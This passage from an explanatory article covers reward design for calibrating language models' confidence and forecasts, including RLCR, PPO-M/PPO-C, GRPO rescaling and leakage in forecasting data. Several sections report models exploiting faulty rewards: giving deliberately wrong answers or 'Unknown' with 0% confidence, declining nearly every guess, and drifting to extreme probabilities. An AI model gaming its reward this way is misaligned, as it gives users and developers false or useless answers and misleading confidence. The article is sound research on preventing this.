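| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The best correction strength, α, differs from model to model, and too strong a correction destroys useful information, so developers need questions with known answers to choose it. Attempts to correct a bias towards long answers show the danger of overcorrection. The older OpenAssistant model has this bias, but several newer reward models, whose developers curated the data against it, penalise correct answers for being long.

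Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unclear how much the correction would improve a forecaster.

### Tying confidence to raters' approval

Leng and colleagues proposed two other repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, and trained models with both. The names come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. If raters chose an answer, the reward model should favour the copy with high confidence. If they rejected it, the copy with low confidence should win. Training minimises

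−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

Here R is the reward, and σ turns a gap in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the reply, obtains a reward r for the rest, and then adjusts that reward:

final reward = r + w(r − average)(s − ½)

The average is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If an answer scores one point above the average, the model gains an extra point for claiming full confidence and loses one for claiming none. If the answer scores one point below the average, the model loses a point for claiming full confidence and gains one for claiming none.

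Both repairs made Llama less overconfident. Its calibration error averaged 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C, compared with 0.46 when it trained on the same kind of prompts with an ordinary reward. Scores on a test of general conversation changed little. But neither repair made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C, close to the 0.55 before RLHF.

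A version for direct preference optimisation did better, cutting Mistral's average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.26 and raising its AUC from 0.55 to 0.61. Further training on the same data without the confidence terms cut the error by about half as much and did not raise the AUC.

Neither repair rewards the model most for reporting an honest probability. PPO-C's reward is linear in s, the same flaw as in rewarding nearness to the outcome. The model therefore does best by claiming full confidence whenever it expects an above-average reward and no confidence whenever it expects a below-average one.

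PPO-M has a similar problem. Suppose the reward model can't tell the answers in a group apart, and raters chose 70% of them. The loss is lowest when the reward for high confidence is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the reward for low confidence. The model then gets a higher reward for high confidence on every answer in the group, including the 30% that raters rejected. The drift penalty and the short training runs probably kept the models from reaching these extremes.

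Both repairs also treat raters' approval as a sign that an answer is right. But a rater's choice shows only that one answer seemed better than another, and both may be right or both wrong. Where datasets recorded how much the answers differed in quality, Leng and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting pairs with a large difference, partly to avoid maths pairs whose answers reached the same solution. PPO-C also compares each answer's reward with the average, so a model that was right 90% of the time would still produce many answers with below-average rewards, and would get a higher reward by expressing doubt about them.

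The repairs could strengthen some of the raters' errors. Hosking's annotators were worst at spotting factual mistakes in assertive text. If an assertive but false answer wins its comparison, PPO-M trains the reward model to give that answer a higher score when the language model states it with high confidence. To avoid this, a developer has to base the reward for confidence on whether the answer is correct, which is easiest for questions whose answers are already known.

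## Scoring-rule rewards on questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, a developer can compute the reward without raters. The model writes an answer and a confidence, such as "Canberra, 90%". A program checks the answer against the key, and a formula computes the reward from the result and the stated confidence. Raters don't judge the prose, so their preference for confident writing can't affect the reward. The developer still has to choose the formula carefully, because some plausible formulas teach a model to claim certainty about everything, and others teach it to give wrong answers on purpose.

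### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Let q be the chance that the model's answer is correct, and p the confidence it states. The simplest reward is one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The expected reward is q whatever p is, so a model loses no reward by claiming 100% confidence every time.

The Brier score alone fixes the confidence but can ruin the answer. By the earlier proof, its expected value as a reward is

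−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

In forecasting, the second term depends only on the event. Here the model influences q by choosing the answer, and the term is zero at both q = 0 and q = 1. A model that is unsure of Australia's capital can therefore earn the highest possible score by answering "banana" with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The expected reward becomes

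q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the best confidence is p = q. An honest model's average reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under four formulas.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness alone | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log score |
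|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log score is also proper, but adding it to the correctness point can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The model does better with the surely wrong answer unless its best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being correct.

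Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every confidence level p, the penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus for being correct. With the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. With the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough unless the developer sets a minimum confidence. A lower minimum requires a larger bonus.

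The combined Brier reward gives a model only a weak incentive to answer hard questions correctly. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when the reward is for correctness alone. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no events if the model gives only a probability, because it then has no separate answer to get wrong.

### Overconfidence without a biased rater

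Rewarding correctness alone is common, and it can make models overconfident even if every grade is accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student with any chance of being right should guess. Nine of the ten popular language-model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

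Developers use such tests to choose between models as well as to train them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

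Overconfidence after post-training therefore doesn't by itself show that raters taught it. However, the argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they state high probabilities, because a grader who checks only the answer gives "Canberra, 60%" the same score as "Canberra, 100%".

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model the cost of a mistake. The instructions might say to answer only if more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

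q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means q > t

At t = 0.9, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. The researchers gave equivalent instructions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, so they would have done better by never answering.

This exam is closely related to RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that combining such exams over many thresholds produces a reward that is best for honest confidence. Suppose a model that states confidence p sits the exam at every threshold below p, and the exam at threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). Adding up the results gives

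- correct answer: 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)²
- wrong answer: −p²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Higher confidence enters the model in more exams, and the extra ones have the largest penalties for mistakes.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would often lack evidence. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They used no drift penalty.

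They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar tasks covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
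| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always claimed certainty. On the unfamiliar tasks, this training made calibration worse than the base model's, even though no raters were involved. RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

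An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in the different answers added up to about 100%, as they should. On unfamiliar tasks, the total was often higher.

Averages across tasks are more reliable evidence of calibration than results on any single task. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the correctness-only model appeared well calibrated because its confidence was 85–100% on every task and its accuracy on this one happened to be about 90%.

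Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same. On unfamiliar tasks, calibration error was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the correctness reward, though RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

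### Training only the confidence

A developer can also prevent deliberate wrong answers by holding the answer fixed while training the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had a model answer a question and then, in a separate step, rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Training adjusted only the second step. The reward was the log score, with confidence kept slightly away from 0% and 100% so that the penalty stayed finite.

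Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with a scoring-rule reward cut its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The model had already been through post-training, so the result suggests that a developer can undo much of the overconfidence in a finished chat model. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, the two repairs that tie confidence to raters' approval, had calibration errors of 0.326 and 0.361.

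The gains carried over unevenly to unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after, but the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model's confidences on commonsense questions had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but were no closer to the actual frequency of right answers. In such cases, a developer could recalibrate the confidences using a sample of questions from the new task.

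Researchers disagree about whether to train answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence of their correctness-only model, using the Brier score. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but the AUC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the two goals may reinforce each other, or that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that separates the two goals because, according to its developers, improving one interferes with improving the other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results show that separate training can work well, at least from a different starting model. Separate training is also safer for a developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy.

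### When models answer wrongly on purpose

Tan and colleagues tested whether faulty formulas cause problems in practice. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on various rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, on two mathematics datasets and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
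|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 75% | 39% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 70% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 75% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 75% | 38% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 74% | 41% | 63% | 21% |

If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model that honestly reports its chance q of being correct has an expected reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half. This gives the model an incentive to give up on questions it would probably get wrong. Its accuracy did fall proportionally more on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A smaller weight on the log score prevented the problem. In theory, that weight is safe only when q is above about 0.5%, which is enough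 for most purposes.

The formula alone isn't enough to predict when a model will learn the trick. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up completely on DeepMath but not on hard BigMath questions, though it got only about a third of those right. When Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the correctness point plus the full log score, it reached 59.5% accuracy, only slightly lower than with RLCR.

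A collapse did occur in a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, or decline by answering −1 with 0% confidence. With the log score, it declined almost every time, while with RLCR it predicted correctly 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

Formulas that favour honest confidence can still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. With a Brier-score reward, stating 80% or 60% when the true chance is 70% lowers the expected reward by the same amount, 0.01. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that gives p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. Under this formula, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.022, while stating 60% lowers it by only 0.014. In general, the more heavily a formula penalised overconfidence relative to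 underconfidence, the less overconfident the trained models were.

A developer could use such a formula to counter overconfidence, but it might make the model less accurate. With the hybrid reward, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on medium DeepMath questions was 23%, compared with 38% for RLCR, even though the formula gives no advantage to a wrong answer. Possibly the reward for attempting an answer is too small. A model that gives an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, and reports that chance honestly, earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under RLCR.

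### Calibrated to what?

Training with a scoring rule calibrates a model to whatever the developer scores it against. If the developer scores it against raters' choices, a model perfectly calibrated to those choices reproduces the raters' errors.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict how a population of raters would choose between two answers. The model gives a probability p that a rater will prefer answer B, and y is 1 if one sampled rater does prefer it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

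1 − (p − y)²

This is the Brier score plus a constant, so the best p is the share of raters who prefer B. One choice per question is enough if there are many questions. The researchers used 50,000 questions with one label each. They got the labels by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge from the viewpoint of randomly chosen personas, so the target was a simulated population rather than real people.

Training Gemma-2-9B reduced the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares to 0.076, from 0.107 when the untrained model reasoned before answering. The trained model agreed with the majority 87% of the time, up from 79%. But if most raters prefer an overconfident forecast to an honest one, rewarding forecasts according to this judge will teach the forecaster to exaggerate, as an ordinary reward model would.

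Marking answers against a key can also introduce errors into the reward. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. If a checker rejects one correct answer in ten because of its wording, and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is certain of its answer earns the most reward on average by stating 90%. For the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers to reduce such errors. If a language model checks the answers, its errors can affect the reward too. For example, some AI graders tend to mark down hedged answers.

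### From known facts to uncertain futures

Questions with known answers mostly test whether a model has learned a fact. A model that assigns a 60% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia should assign 100% once it has enough knowledge. But a forecaster who gives a government a 70% chance of falling may already have all the evidence available today and be uncertain only about what people will do next.

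Damani and colleagues note that their theorem about RLCR's reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, and the guessing game shows that training with this reward on simple random events can calibrate a model to them. But a model trained on factual questions may learn to judge its uncertainty by signs that don't work for forecasts. For example, it might learn to lower its confidence when several attempts at a question give different answers. If it then reads a detailed account of a cabinet in crisis, every attempt may conclude that the government will probably fall. If the model takes this agreement as a sign of knowledge, it could say 95% when the right forecast is 70%.

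The HotpotQA training comes somewhat closer to forecasting because the model has to notice when evidence is missing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also comes closer, applying Brier-type rewards to agents' predictions of whether they will complete tasks in text games and a simulated online shop. Those outcomes are in the future, but they depend largely on the agent's own ability.

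Damani, Bani-Harouni, Tan and their colleagues did not test their trained models on forecasts of world events. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, they trained OpenForecaster on questions drawn from news reports, and its improved calibration carried over to popular benchmarks. According to *AlphaBet* (2026), OpenForecaster's reward also combines a confidence score with a bonus for a correct answer, so the general design works for open-ended forecasts.

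This makes it plausible that the two tasks share some skills. It is weaker evidence that training on facts would improve forecasts, because factual questions give a model little practice with chance, while forecasting questions involve both chance and missing knowledge. A developer could test this fairly easily by giving an RLCR model and a counterpart rewarded only for correctness the same forecasting questions, with evidence from before the events, and comparing their Brier scores.

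## Rewards from forecasting questions that have resolved

A developer can have a model forecast real events instead of training it on known facts, and base the reward on what happens. In either case, no rater has to judge the answer. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and some outcomes aren't known until months later. A common training algorithm can also make a proper score reward exaggerated probabilities.

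### One day in a training loop

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models every day on questions about the next day. Their loop runs as follows.

1. Scripts collect upcoming events from 72 websites and turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle objectively. About 2,000 remain, and the system keeps 500, balanced across subjects.
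2. At 20:00 the forecasting model receives the questions. It has to search the web at least once before stating a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes.
4. Each attempt earns −(p − y)², the negative Brier score, or −1 if it contains no valid probability.
5. The training algorithm compares the four attempts and makes the better ones more likely.

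Most developers use questions that have already resolved instead of waiting for outcomes. They set an evidence cutoff date for each question and show the model only material from before that date. The outcome must also be absent from the model's earlier training data, so *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses only questions whose cutoff dates fall after the release of its starting model.

The algorithm in the last step is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive result and less likely to produce the others. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of falling, and the four attempts give 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

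| Forecast | Result if the government falls | Result if it survives | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

Training strengthens the honest forecast most only on average, over many similar questions. On the single question about this government, training strengthens some other forecast more, whatever the outcome.

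Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days, saving a version of each model every day. They then tested each version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and calibration error gradually fell.

### What the training has achieved

Before it compared scoring rules, Turtel's group trained forecasters on outcomes in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The group trained DeepSeek-R1 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money and the price serves as the crowd's probability. A second round added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before each forecast date. It saw each question only once, because repetition led it to memorize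 the outcomes. The group tested it on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with a modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, another algorithm (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably far larger, but closed only about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Its forecasts still contained some information that the market price lacked. In a simulation that bet on one share per question and charged a cent in costs, it made a profit of $52, and o1 made $39.

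A model with poor reasoning often gets yes-or-no questions right by luck, which is a drawback for training. Chandak and colleagues instead used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another checked and edited them, leaving about 52,000.

Chandak and colleagues also compared rewards. The one they call the Brier reward is the same as RLCR's, so it includes one point for a correct answer. A model trained on it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Their own reward adds a second point for a correct answer, which cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy. Honest confidence still earns the highest reward, and with it, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% now adds 0.0575 to the expected reward instead of 0.0075.

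In these experiments the model forecast from evidence that someone else had gathered. *AlphaBet* describes a model trained to search a news archive itself and to forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. The 1,028 training events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. On one test, training lowered the Brier score of the starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so they can reach 2.) Training on one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before an event resolved.

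The same paper measured separately how much training had improved the model's searching and its forecasting. Other models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better when they read articles found by the trained model than when they read articles found by the untrained one. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

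### Ranking forecasts by nearness to the outcome

In an earlier experiment, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*) had a model write two forecasts for each of 9,427 resolved questions and ranked the one nearer the outcome first. They then trained the model on these rankings by direct preference optimisation, as if a rater had made the choices.

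This reward isn't proper, because it favours certainty in the same way as a rater who picks the forecast nearer the outcome. According to the paper, the Brier score penalises large errors more heavily, but the ranking discards the size of the error.

On questions with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 80% beats one of 70% in seven cases out of ten. If training reaches its ideal result, direct preference optimisation multiplies the odds of the model forecasting 80% rather than 70% by (7/3)^(1/β). Turtel and colleagues set β, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.1, which makes the multiplier about 4,800. A model that began by giving the two forecasts equally often would end up giving 80% almost every time.

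Yet the trained models did better on 2,300 later questions. The Brier score of DeepSeek-R1 14B fell from 0.212 to 0.197, and the score of Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.221 to 0.200. Copies trained on randomly shuffled rankings scored 0.212 and 0.214, so most of the improvement came from the outcome information in the rankings.

An improper reward can help if the starting forecasts are too cautious and training stops early enough. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The trained DeepSeek model gave the actual outcome a probability above about 78% on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and below about 29% on 8.5% of questions, up from 7.5%. Better reasoning could produce a similar pattern, and Turtel and colleagues did not report calibration. A developer using this method would have to monitor calibration and stop training in time, whereas a Brier reward on the same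 questions is highest on average when the model forecasts honestly.

### How noisy one outcome is

Unlike a rater's bias, the noise in outcomes averages out, but only over many questions. When the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% beats one of 80% by an average of 0.01 in Brier score, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 340 unrelated questions. For a forecast of 75%, reaching the same threshold takes about 1,300.

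Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of this noise on training. Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first measured how close the model came to the right answer. The second treated the right answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no with that chance, and scored the model against the draw. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model trained on closeness got about 75% of answers right. The model trained on random draws got about 65% right, no better than the model trained on format alone, which got about 67.5%.

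Levy also trained models on real resolved questions, and they ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Using market prices as targets worked better. But Levy used only 512 examples, about a twentieth of the smaller dataset in the Polymarket experiment, where training on outcomes did improve forecasts. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also regrets using the standard form of GRPO, which rescales rewards, and says this choice weakens the thesis's results on outcome training.

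Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that whether market prices or outcomes are the better training target depends on how many similar events there are. A market price is usually closer to the true chance than a single outcome is. With enough similar events, the outcomes average out to the true chance, while errors in the market prices may remain. US presidential elections happen only every four years, so a model can learn little about them from outcomes alone, whereas daily temperatures provide far more examples.

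### When rescaling undoes a proper score

Standard GRPO subtracts the average of a group's rewards from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. The division keeps updates at a similar size across easy and hard questions, but it changes which forecast earns the most reward.

In the government example, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the government falls and 0.168 if it survives. The large penalties for a confident miss are therefore divided by a number about three times as large as the small rewards for a confident success are. After the division, forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% average −0.66, −0.03, +0.32 and +0.38. Training now strengthens the 90% forecast most, although the score is still the Brier score.

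*AlphaBet* gives a general proof, building on work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec. When the group of attempts is large, the model learns as if someone had divided each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question with a Brier reward and attempts that lie close together, this works out to approximately

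target odds = true odds × odds of the model's current forecast

If the true chance is 70% and the model forecasts 70%, training moves its forecast towards 84%. Once the forecast reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%. For any event with a true chance above 50%, a model that starts by forecasting the true chance will not settle on any forecast below 100%, apart from the effect of a small constant that developers add to avoid dividing by zero.

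Turtel and colleagues observed this drift. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Many of the forecasts with standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and its forecast was 0.

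The *AlphaBet* experiments isolate the cause better, because the runs differed only in whether they included the division. The division made both the Brier and log scores worse, whichever of them served as the reward. The answer the model rated most likely was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the forecasts got worse. In theory, the division can either flatten or sharpen forecasts on questions with more than two answers, but in these runs it sharpened them.

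Rescaling may not explain why Levy's models settled on 50%, since it tends to push forecasts on yes-or-no questions away from 50%. Noise or too little training is at least as likely a cause.

The runs in which forecasts drifted to extremes involved no raters, so a developer who finds overly extreme forecasts should rule out this fault before blaming the raters.

### Information from after the cutoff date

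A model that trains on past questions may see evidence published after the date of the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from search engines. A search for a Japanese peace group, limited to the months before it won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, returned a page that mentioned the prize. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, favoured pages about US politics, probably because the search engine had learned the connection from the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

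Such leaks distort training as well as tests. Suppose a certain kind of news report written before an event correctly signals the outcome 70% of the time. If a tenth of these reports in the training data were actually written after the event and are always right, the reports will be right 73% of the time in training, and a proper score will push the model's forecasts toward 73%. With more leaks, the model will rely even more heavily than it should on such reports when it forecasts events that haven't happened yet.

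A question's text can also reveal the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks, its forecasts got worse.

A subtler leak comes from choosing questions because they have resolved. If a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 had already resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Turtel's group limited its Polymarket test to questions originally scheduled to close by the time it built the dataset, but describes no such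 step for the training questions.

Training on questions in date order prevents the model from using later events to infer the outcomes of earlier ones. Paleka and colleagues object that the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because it has just learned about the events immediately before each question. The order may matter little in practice, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

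### Late outcomes and shared outcomes

Training on live questions avoids these leaks but loses many outcomes. Because websites were slow or events had been postponed, an average of 36% of questions in Han and colleagues' system had no outcome available on the following evening, and the system discards them.

Discarding questions whose outcomes the system can't find biases the rewards unless the missing outcomes resemble the others. Suppose the system finds 80% of yes outcomes in time but only 50% of no outcomes, perhaps because news sites report what happened sooner than what didn't. Among events with a 70% chance, 79% of the outcomes it finds will be yes, and the model will learn to forecast 79%. Waiting longer would reduce this bias, but a daily loop can't wait until next summer for a question to resolve.

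Many outcomes also depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions about government policy all depend on an election in which each side has an even chance. A model that forecasts 50% on every question has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that forecasts every question as if one side were certain to win scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. If a developer trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest score, and two of them are certain of opposite results, the developer will always keep an overconfident model. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that no single event decides the result.

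### Where human judgement returns

People, or models used in their place, still choose the questions. Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency because its users like to bet on them. News reports are more likely to cover things that happened than things that didn't. One dataset made from news articles includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. A model trained on such questions could learn that oddly specific events usually happen. This bias comes from the sample of questions, not from anyone's view of probability.

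Someone also has to decide how each question resolved. One Polymarket question in Levy's data asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. A language model's summary of the news gave the answer as yes, and Levy's trained model then forecast 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. The summary was only evidence for the forecast, but if the same language model had been used to decide the outcome, the forecast of 100% would have been rewarded.

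Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated system that judges outcomes. If 5% of judgments are wrong at random, the best-scoring forecast is 94% for a 99% event and 68% for a 70% event, so random errors train the forecaster to give probabilities closer to 50%. A judge who tends to say yes in doubtful cases would instead raise every forecast. However, a judge who doesn't see the forecast can't favour a confident one, which is an advantage over a rater who compares two answers.

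Open-ended answers also need a checker to decide whether they match the true answer. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model for this, checked its decisions by hand, and found that it was right at least 95% of the time. The developer should hide the forecaster's stated confidence from the checker.

Raters' preferences can re-enter the reward most directly when developers grade the reasoning. To stop their model from producing gibberish, Turtel and colleagues added a scorer that penalised nonsense and missing explanations, and could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Suppose the scorer rates confident explanations slightly higher, giving 0.05 more to an explanation for a forecast of 100% than to one for 50%. If the bonus rises linearly between them, it equals the earlier confidence bonus with λ = 0.1, and the forecast with the highest expected reward for a 70%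 event becomes 75%. A penalty for an unreadable answer doesn't have this effect, because it is the same for every probability. The extra rewards in *AlphaBet* are also safer in this way, because they depend only on the format of the answer and the use of tools.

Han and colleagues also describe Echo, a system from UniPat AI that rewards the forecasting process according to written criteria instead of the outcome. These grades can be given before the question resolves, but their quality depends on whoever wrote the criteria.

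### Forecasts that change the event

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the chance of the event, but publishing a forecast sometimes does affect it. Suppose a widely read model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors react so strongly that the chance of failure is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% is then accurate, because it makes the chance exactly 50%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the chance 90%, and a forecast of 0% makes it 10%, so each has an expected penalty of only 0.10. The reward therefore favours either extreme over the accurate forecast, even though a forecast of 100% makes the bank likely to fail.

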